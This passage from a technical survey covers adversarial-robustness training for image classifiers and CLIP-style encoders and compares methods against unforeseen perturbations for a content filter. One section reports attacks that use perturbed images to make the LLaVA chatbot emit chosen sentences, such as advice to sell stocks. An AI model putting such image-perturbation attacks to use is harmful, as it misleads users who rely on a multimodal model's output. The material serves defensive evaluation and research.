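| $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_2$ 1 | 1.14 |
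| $\ell_2$ 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 16.12 |

Robustness should probably carry over in the three cases with low multiples, while a multiple of 16.12 allows much more movement. The budgets explain much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An encoder whose output changes little within the small $\ell_2$ set can therefore still change a lot within the $\ell_\infty$ set.

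To use the bound for the content filter, the platform would need the stretching factor of its head, the variation of its encoder and an expansion function for the attacks it wants to withstand. It could estimate the variation with an embedding attack like those described earlier. If the attack moves the embedding a distance $r$ from the clean image's, the greatest distance between two allowed versions is at least $r$, and at most $2r$ if the attack is the best possible. Real attacks may miss the worst case, so the estimate may be too low. The expansion function is harder to obtain, because nobody can measure it for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The multiples in the table come from one architecture and four pairs of pixel perturbations, and they describe the networks' final scores rather than embeddings. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual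 loss poorly.

### How well the known threat predicts the rest

Public rankings mostly report accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so a platform would want to know how well that accuracy predicts robustness to other attacks. Among the 12 adversarially trained networks in the 2019 table, the correlation with mUAR is 0.59 for the $\ell_\infty$ score and 0.96 for the $\ell_2$ score.

An $\ell_2$ test therefore looks like a useful addition to the usual $\ell_\infty$ test. But all 12 networks share one architecture. mUAR also includes an $\ell_1$ attack and a JPEG attack, which resemble $\ell_2$ perturbations in some ways, so the correlation with warps or snow alone could be much lower.

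Accuracy under one perturbation is also a weak predictor of accuracy under another when network design varies. Singh and colleagues report results for 24 networks, covering three architectures, two stems and four training recipes, all trained with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget. Across these networks, $\ell_\infty$ accuracy correlates at 0.66 with $\ell_2$ accuracy and at 0.46 with $\ell_1$ accuracy. The correlation with $\ell_2$ accuracy is 0.92 among the networks with a convolutional stem and 0.62 among those with a patch stem.

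Of two models, the one more robust to one attack can be much less robust to another. The ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem and the full recipe has 48.6% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, 15 points more than the Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a convolutional stem and the basic recipe. But its accuracy is lower under both unseen attacks, at 38.0% against 40.0% for $\ell_2$ and 14.9% against 23.8% for $\ell_1$.

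Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack is an even less reliable guide when comparing hardened networks with standard ones. In the later ImageNet-UA results, the ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations has 38.9% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the standard ConvNeXt-V2-L has 0%. But on UA2, which measures performance against eight unforeseen attacks, the ResNet-50 scores 10.0 and the ConvNeXt-V2-L scores 19.2. A platform that ruled out every model with zero $\ell_\infty$ accuracy would therefore discard the one that does better against the unforeseen attacks.

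## Training against several or unspecified perturbations

Training against one type of perturbation leaves a model exposed to others. Some developers therefore train against several types. Others don't specify types and instead limit how much the image can change by a more general measure, such as how different it looks to a person.

### Training on the average or the worst loss

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against a set $K$ of perturbation types. In both, the training program attacks each image once per type. It then either adds up the resulting losses or keeps only the highest:

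$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{A\in K}\,\max_{x'\in S_A(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{A\in K}\,\max_{x'\in S_A(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Average training is meant to give good average accuracy, and worst-case training is meant to give good union accuracy. With three perturbation types, both take about three times as long as training against one, because the attacks account for most of the computation.

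Suppose a model's losses on three attacked versions of an image are 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. Worst-case training uses only the third version, where the model is weakest. But if the losses were 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0, worst-case training would discard two versions that were almost as useful. This is the main argument for averaging the losses instead.

### Choosing the worst step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the types within a single attack. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), covers $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations. Each step of the attack works as follows:

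1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Propose three new perturbations, one for each norm, by taking the kind of step that suits it.
3. Project each proposal into its own allowed set.
4. Compute the loss for each proposal and keep the one with the highest.

If $v_p$ is the step for norm $p$ and $\Pi_p$ is the projection, then

$$\delta_p^{\,t+1} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \underset{\delta_p^{\,t+1}}{\arg\max}\; L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta_p^{\,t+1},\, y\big).$$

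The three proposals share one gradient, so MSD takes about twice as long as training against a single type.

MSD has the same objective as worst-case training. If each of the three separate attacks found the most damaging perturbation in its own set, the most damaging of those three would also be the most damaging in the union. MSD can therefore improve on worst-case training only because real attacks do not reliably find the most damaging perturbation.

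Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. They reported union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST, MSD again came first with 58.4%, but worst-case training (42.1%) beat average training (34.9%). Worst-case training was hard to tune on MNIST. Only 10% of the settings they tried for it reached more than 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of MSD's settings reached more than 50%.

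MSD's lead on CIFAR-10 disappeared under stronger testing. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, attacked the original MSD network again and found a union accuracy of 41.4%. Their $\ell_\infty$ budget was slightly larger (8/255, or 0.031), but accuracy also fell from 53.0% to 46.5% under $\ell_1$ attack with the same budget as before. When they trained networks themselves, worst-case training reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. MSD is still faster and may be easier to tune, but it doesn't seem to produce a more robust network than well-tuned worst-case training.

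### Leaving out one of the norms

Croce and Hein reduce the computation further by not training on $\ell_2$ perturbations. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses one attack per batch of images, either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$. They justify it with a geometric result that is exact for linear classifiers. A slightly weaker version of the result has a short proof.

Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over a rival, and let $w$ hold the weights that determine this lead. An $\ell_1$ attack with budget $\varepsilon_1$ can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon_\infty$ by at most $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. If neither attack can fool the classifier, both reductions are smaller than $m$. Therefore

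$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1 \;<\; \frac{m^2}{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

An $\ell_2$ attack with budget $\varepsilon_2$ can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2$, so it also fails if $\varepsilon_2 \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

For CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for $\ell_1$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, this gives an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.61. The exact result is 0.62, and both are above the usual 0.5. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein use budgets of 255 for $\ell_1$ and 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, which give an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. With the $\ell_1$ budget of 75 that Singh and colleagues used, the $\ell_2$ budget would be only about 1.1, so the argument would not cover the $\ell_2$ budget of 2 that they used.

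The result seems to hold approximately for neural networks, even though they aren't linear. During worst-case training on all three types, the $\ell_2$ attack almost never produced the highest loss. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT, which uses no $\ell_2$ attacks, kept 66.4% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on $\ell_2$ alone.

E-AT chooses the attack for each batch at random, with a probability that depends on $e_1$ and $e_\infty$, the model's recent error rates under the two attacks. Its objective is in effect

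$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}} q_p \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big], \qquad q_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty}.$$

The model therefore trains more often on the attack that currently does more damage. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), an earlier and simpler method, picks each of the three norms with equal probability.

### Quick fine-tuning of a hardened model

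Training against several perturbation types can start from a model already hardened against one. Croce and Hein took a ResNet-18 hardened against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and trained it on several types for three more passes over CIFAR-10. The table compares this with 80 passes from random weights and with the figures that Maini and colleagues reported. Accuracy is union accuracy in percent, and times are for one GPU.

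| Method | Seconds per pass | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein, from random weights | Croce and Hein, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 151 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 7.7 (starting point) |
| Average | 479 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Worst case | 466 | 34.9 | 44.0 | 42.2 |
| MSD | 306 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| SAT | 161 | – | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| E-AT | 160 | – | 42.4 | 42.2 |

After three training passes, every method is within two points of the accuracy it reaches with full training. The methods differ much more in training time than in accuracy. E-AT takes about a third as long as worst-case training, and its accuracy is at most 1.6 points lower.

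Fine-tuning also makes larger networks practical. Croce and Hein applied three passes of E-AT to a very large CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack but 8.1% under $\ell_1$. This raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, the highest reported at the time. On ImageNet, a single pass raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%.

E-AT needs a starting model that is already robust. Three passes of E-AT on a standard ResNet-18 gave only 29.8% union accuracy and reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 passes, union accuracy was 40.0% and clean accuracy was 76.0%, still below the 43.2% and 84.6% obtained when the starting model was hardened against $\ell_\infty$. This matters for the content filter because most public encoders are standard models.

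### Adding a newly found attack

Suppose the platform has a model that is robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and discovers that uploaders now change a few pixels by a large amount. It could fine-tune the model on $\ell_1$ perturbations alone or on both types. Croce and Hein tried each option on XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, with one pass over ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

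| XCiT-S | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | $\ell_2$ 2 | $\ell_1$ 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened against $\ell_\infty$ | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| Then fine-tuned on $\ell_1$ only | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |
| Then fine-tuned with E-AT | 68.0 | 36.4 | 51.3 | 28.4 |

Training only on the new $\ell_1$ attack gives the best $\ell_1$ accuracy but loses 16.5 points against the old attack, three times as much as E-AT loses. Union accuracy is 26.7% after E-AT and at most 25.2% after $\ell_1$-only training. The gap is much larger for the big CIFAR-10 network, where union accuracy is 51.2% after E-AT and at most 33.9% after $\ell_1$-only training. A defender who adds a new attack to training should therefore keep training on the earlier ones.

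This was a single update, whereas a real platform would face a growing list of attacks. Worst-case training takes longer with each added attack. Picking one attack per batch keeps training time about the same, but each attack then gets a smaller share of the training. Croce and Hein's experiments don't show how many times a defender could repeat the update before accuracy on older attacks or clean images fell too far. Each update to a shared encoder would also require retraining its heads.

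### Perceptual adversarial training

A list of attacks always leaves some out. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead train against a single perceptual budget of the kind described earlier. Their distance measure, LPIPS, works as follows:

1. Run both images through a trained network and record the features at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, rescale the list of features to length 1.
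3. Divide each layer's features by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join all the layers into one vector $\phi(x)$.
4. Compute the distance $d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then uses the ordinary min-max objective with this distance as the budget:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

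The allowed set has a complicated shape, so projecting an image back into it is difficult. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues developed replaces the fixed limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\; M(x',y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

Here $M$ is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an image within the budget that the model misclassifies, and PAT uses a faster version of this search.

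On 100 ImageNet classes, the network trained with PAT kept 32.5% accuracy against the union of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks. Training on $\ell_2$ perturbations gave 12.3% and training on $\ell_\infty$ gave 0.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements of how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were.

But the five test attacks were not entirely new to the network. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the others and includes a large part of the perturbations they can produce. The result therefore shows that training on one broad set of perturbations can protect against several narrower sets. It is weaker evidence about attacks outside that set, such as easily visible patches. This limitation matters for the content filter because its opponents can use visible changes.

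PAT also fails to defend against much of the range of perturbations it is meant to cover. A full-strength perceptual attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues studied to 2.4% on the 100 ImageNet classes.

### Penalising movement of the output

Variation regularisation, the training method that Dai and colleagues built on their bound, penalises a model when two allowed versions of the same image produce very different outputs. For an encoder $g$ and head $h$, the objective is

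$$\min_{g,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L\big(h(g(x')),y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|g(x')-g(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the distance between the network's outputs for two perturbed copies of the image. Projected gradient descent adjusts both perturbations at once to make this distance as large as it can. Dai and colleagues treated the whole network as $g$ in most of their experiments, so they measured the distance between its final scores.

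The table compares ResNet-18s trained with and without the penalty. Union accuracy covers the known attack, larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations, warps and recolouring. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and known attack | $\lambda$ | Clean | Known attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0 → 1 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0 → 0.5 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
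| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0 → 0.2 | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0 → 0.1 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 25.7 → 31.8 |

Union accuracy improves in every case, and accuracy against the known attack rises slightly, but accuracy on clean images can fall substantially. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ network gains 10 points of union accuracy and loses 10 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy rises by only one point and clean accuracy falls by six.

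The penalty works better with perceptual training, at least on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 trained with PAT and a small perceptual budget had 86.6% clean accuracy but only 2.1% union accuracy against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, warping and recolouring attacks. Adding the penalty raised union accuracy to 24.9% and left clean accuracy at 85.1%. Doubling the perceptual budget without the penalty gave 27.8% union accuracy, but clean accuracy dropped to 71.6%. The penalty helped mostly against warps, raising accuracy from 5.8% to 44.9%. It lowered accuracy by about seven points under each of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

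### Listed and perceptual training against unseen attacks

Croce and Hein compared the two strategies on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks outside the usual pixel budgets. The PAT network is a ResNet-50 and the others are WideResNets, a wider variant, so the comparison isn't exact. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Standard | $\ell_\infty$ training | PAT | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pixels anywhere | 0.1 | 7.3 | 23.3 | 39.5 |
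| 5 × 5 patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| Frame one pixel wide | 2.6 | 26.2 | 21.7 | 30.5 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 25.6 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 53.5 | 58.6 |
| Mean | 12.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 40.4 |
| Union | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.9 |

E-AT has the highest mean and union accuracy, but its advantage over $\ell_\infty$ training comes entirely from the first four attacks, on which it averages 36.6%, compared with 15.1% for the $\ell_\infty$ network. On fog, snow, Gabor and Elastic, it averages 44.3%, slightly below the $\ell_\infty$ network's 46.0%. Three of the first four attacks make large changes to a few pixels, much as $\ell_1$ perturbations do. Adding $\ell_1$ perturbations to training therefore seems to protect against similar attacks but help little against the rest.

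PAT is by far the best of the hardened networks against fog. If uploaders used only fog, the filter would perform worse with the listed strategy than with no adversarial training.

### Image mixing and learned noise

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several of these methods on their own benchmark. They also combined $\ell_\infty$ training with PixMix, a data augmentation method that mixes other pictures into the training images. The Meta Noise Generator (MNG) by Madaan, Shin and Hwang learns what noise to add during training and trains the model to produce similar outputs for clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image.

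The table gives clean accuracy and UA2 in percent. The ImageNet tests used ResNet-50s on 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 tests used WideResNets and an adapted version of the benchmark with different budgets, so the UA2 scores for the two datasets aren't comparable.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | standard | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
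| ImageNet, 100 classes | $\ell_2$ 18.8 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | PAT + variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 + PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 + PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
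| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNG | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 92.4 | 51.5 |

In the paper's main text, PAT raises UA2 from 22.6 to 26.2, but an $\ell_2$ network in the appendix reaches 25.0, which reduces the gain to 1.2 points. PAT still looks like the better choice because its clean accuracy is also 3.4 points higher than that network's. Adding variation regularisation raises UA2 by a further 3.3 points, but here it lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points, unlike in the CIFAR-10 tests by Dai and colleagues.

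The claim for learned noise is more misleading. The main text reports an increase from 21.4 to 51.1 over the "best" baseline, but 21.4 is the result for the $\ell_2$ network with a budget of 2. That network's clean accuracy is almost the same as a standard network's (95.8%), which is odd for such a large budget and suggests that its adversarial training had little effect. The appendix lists an $\ell_\infty$ network with 39.8, and another table lists the $\ell_2$ network with 45.8. Compared with 45.8, MNG gains 5.3 points instead of almost 30.

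More training data works as well as learned noise. The networks in the last two rows of the table were trained on a version of CIFAR-10 about 1,000 times larger, generated by a diffusion model. Ordinary $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ training on these images matched MNG's UA2 and gave higher clean accuracy.

PixMix is unusual because it improves both clean accuracy and UA2 at each $\ell_\infty$ budget. The best PixMix network's UA2 is only 1.6 points higher than that of the $\ell_2$ network with a budget of 1. Since $\ell_2$ training alone gives higher UA2 than $\ell_\infty$ training alone, combining it with PixMix would be an obvious next test.

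### From small classifiers to large encoders

Quick fine-tuning has the best evidence on realistic images. Croce and Hein tested it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50s and two small transformers, and one pass with E-AT took about 13.5 hours. The tests of PAT and variation regularisation used ResNets and other small networks on at most 100 classes. The tests of PixMix and MNG used only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. None of these experiments used a large pretrained encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2.

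Another obstacle is that nearly all these objectives include a classification loss, which requires labelled images and a head, and training for one task may make the encoder less useful for others. The variation penalty needs no labels, but an encoder could minimise it by giving every image the same embedding. Without a classification loss, a developer would need another way to keep the embeddings informative. FARE, a method for hardening CLIP, does this by keeping them close to the original encoder's.

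## Encoders made more robust after pretraining

Anyone who makes a public encoder more robust must either keep each image's embedding close to the original or retrain every head that depends on the encoder. TeCoA and FARE, the two main methods for CLIP, handle this very differently.

### TeCoA: adversarial training with class names

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. If $t_k$ is the text embedding for ImageNet class $k$, the score of that class is the cosine similarity $f_k(x) = \cos(g(x), t_k)$, and training solves

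$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x')}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x')}}\right].$$

Only the image encoder changes. The text embeddings stay fixed, and projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the perturbed image $x'$.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this loss. It involves only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training could double one embedding's length and halve another's without changing the loss. This would not affect zero-shot classification, but it would affect a linear head or a language model that uses the embeddings.

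### FARE: copying the original encoder

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose instead, uses the original encoder $g_0$ as a teacher. Its loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(g, x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x') - g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The frozen original encoder computes the embedding of the clean image. PGD then searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original embedding, and a training step reduces that distance.

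FARE uses the original embedding as the target, so it needs no labels and can train on any collection of images. This target also prevents the collapse described at the end of the previous section, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a high loss. The clean image is one of the allowed versions, so a low loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their original positions.

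This closeness is what lets the platform keep its old heads. Suppose every perturbed embedding of a picture lies within a distance $r$ of the original clean one. A linear head's lead for class $y$ over class $k$ then changes by at most $\|w_y - w_k\|_2\, r$, so a picture with a larger lead than that keeps its label. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar result for zero-shot classification. They state it for clean images, but the same proof gives, for a perturbed image and any text embedding $t$,

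$$|\cos(g(x'),t) - \cos(g_0(x),t)| \le \frac{2\,\|g(x') - g_0(x)\|_2}{\|g_0(x)\|_2}.$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the perturbed one is 0.5 away, the similarity changes by at most 0.1. In practice nobody knows $r$ exactly, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

Both methods need far less computation than pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

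### Zero-shot accuracy under attack

The table gives Schlarmann and colleagues' results, in percent, for CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. The number after each name is the perturbation budget used in training, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255. The attacks are two of AutoAttack's gradient searches.

| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 13 other datasets: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
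| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is clearly more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget.

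FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE-4 scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under both attacks, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer would score. Without PCAM, both encoders average about 31%, so the lead is not evidence that FARE-4 is more robust.

FARE can also greatly reduce an encoder's accuracy on unusual pictures. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy drops from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE-2 and to 18.3% with FARE-4. A platform should therefore measure clean accuracy on its own pictures before it swaps encoders, even though the swap requires no retraining.

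### Hardened CLIP inside a chatbot

LLaVA can use a FARE encoder in place of CLIP's without any other change. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded every time, even with a perturbation limit of 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 2.0% of attempts against FARE-2 and never against FARE-4. The attack used 10,000 search steps. It was much less successful with 500, so a quicker test would have overstated the defence. With only 150 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 2% against FARE-4 is plausible.

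They also reused perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo, another model built on CLIP. These reduced LLaVA's caption score on COCO to 25.5 with the original encoder but left it at 115.9 with FARE-2, about the same as on clean pictures. This is an easy test for FARE because the perturbations were computed on a model with a standard encoder, and those computed on hardened encoders work better against other hardened encoders.

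Making the encoder more robust makes LLaVA somewhat worse at identifying what is in an image. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP, 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

### DAFT: captions as a second signal

DAFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, adds captions to FARE's objective. If $t^+$ is the embedding of the picture's own caption and $t^-$ that of the most similar wrong caption in the batch, the loss on a perturbed image is

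$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(g(x'),t^-) - \cos(g(x'),t^+) + a\big) + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is zero once the right caption beats the wrong one by a margin $a$ of 0.2. The second is FARE's loss, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.5. The loss uses captions because they describe much more of a picture than class names do.

Wang and colleagues retrained the earlier methods on the same captioned COCO photographs, with a budget of 4/255. Zero-shot accuracy is a percentage averaged over eleven datasets. Caption scores are CIDEr scores with LLaVA, averaged over two datasets, and the original CLIP gets 102.4.

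| Method | Zero-shot: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 |

DAFT is one or two points more accurate than FARE under attack and loses about as much on clean images. The choice of training images seems to matter far more. On the same eleven datasets, the FARE-4 encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet averages 62.6% on clean images, 45.9% at 2/255 and 31.0% at 4/255. The two papers used different test samples, but that is very unlikely to explain the nine-point gap at 4/255. COCO is much smaller than ImageNet, so someone with a large collection of unlabelled images would probably gain more from training on all of them with FARE than from adding captions to a small collection.

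One of DAFT's control experiments is also puzzling. When the training used the least similar wrong caption instead of the most similar, robust zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the caption term becoming zero too early. But training with FARE's term alone gives 37.7%, so that term should have kept the encoder robust. Either that run left the term out or something else went wrong.

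A related method, LEAF, hardens CLIP's text encoder instead. On its own it wouldn't help a filter that only looks at pictures.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

FARE keeps its embeddings close to CLIP's, which may limit how robust it can become. AdvXL drops this constraint and adversarially trains very large vision transformers, first on web-scale data, with CLIP's text encoder supplying the classes, and then on ImageNet. This makes the encoder robust during pretraining rather than after it. The resulting embeddings don't match CLIP's, so a chatbot has to be trained to use them.

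In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) did this with two AdvXL encoders, ViT-H ("huge") and ViT-G ("giant"). They compared the results with FARE and with Sim-CLIP, another method that makes CLIP more robust without labels while keeping it close to the original. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and percentage accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about words that appear in pictures.

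| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | TextVQA: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 15.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 106.8 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 108.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 43.9 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
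| AdvXL ViT-G | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 14.5 | 10.2 |

At 4/255, the caption score with ViT-G is more than twice the score with FARE. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of large-scale adversarial training, because the AdvXL encoders are also bigger and the language model had a chance to adapt to them. Malik and colleagues describe clean performance as comparable to that of earlier robust models, but on clean TextVQA images the ViT-G model scores nine points below FARE and twenty below CLIP.

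They also propose a quick check for whether a hardened encoder will suit a language model. The check fits a linear map $W$ that minimises the average of $\|g_c(x) - W g_r(x)\|_2^2$, where $g_c$ is CLIP's encoder and $g_r$ the hardened one, and then attacks zero-shot classification through $W$. Smaller networks hardened on ImageNet alone fell below 60% accuracy on every dataset, while the two AdvXL encoders stayed robust. The attack was mild (ten steps at 1/255), so the check is better for ruling encoders out than for approving them.

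*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applied adversarial training to the whole chatbot. With a robust encoder, this added 1.9 points to caption scores and 4.3 points to question-answering accuracy. With the standard CLIP encoder, it made the model worse on both clean and attacked pictures. This fits Croce and Hein's finding that quick adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust starting point. FARE succeeds starting from standard CLIP, but it changes the encoder itself. The chatbot training mainly adjusted the parts behind the encoder, which may be unable to repair an embedding that an attack has moved too far.

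### Resistance to changes outside ℓ∞

All the robust scores in the tables above are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They don't measure how robust these encoders are when an uploader warps a picture or covers part of it, and for now the best evidence on that is indirect.

The classifiers discussed in earlier sections that were hardened against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also gained a fair amount of $\ell_2$ robustness. They gained much less robustness to large changes in a few pixels, and they stayed weak against some visible overlays, such as Kaleidoscope. FARE and TeCoA train against the same kind of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so a CLIP encoder hardened with either method could easily have similar gaps.

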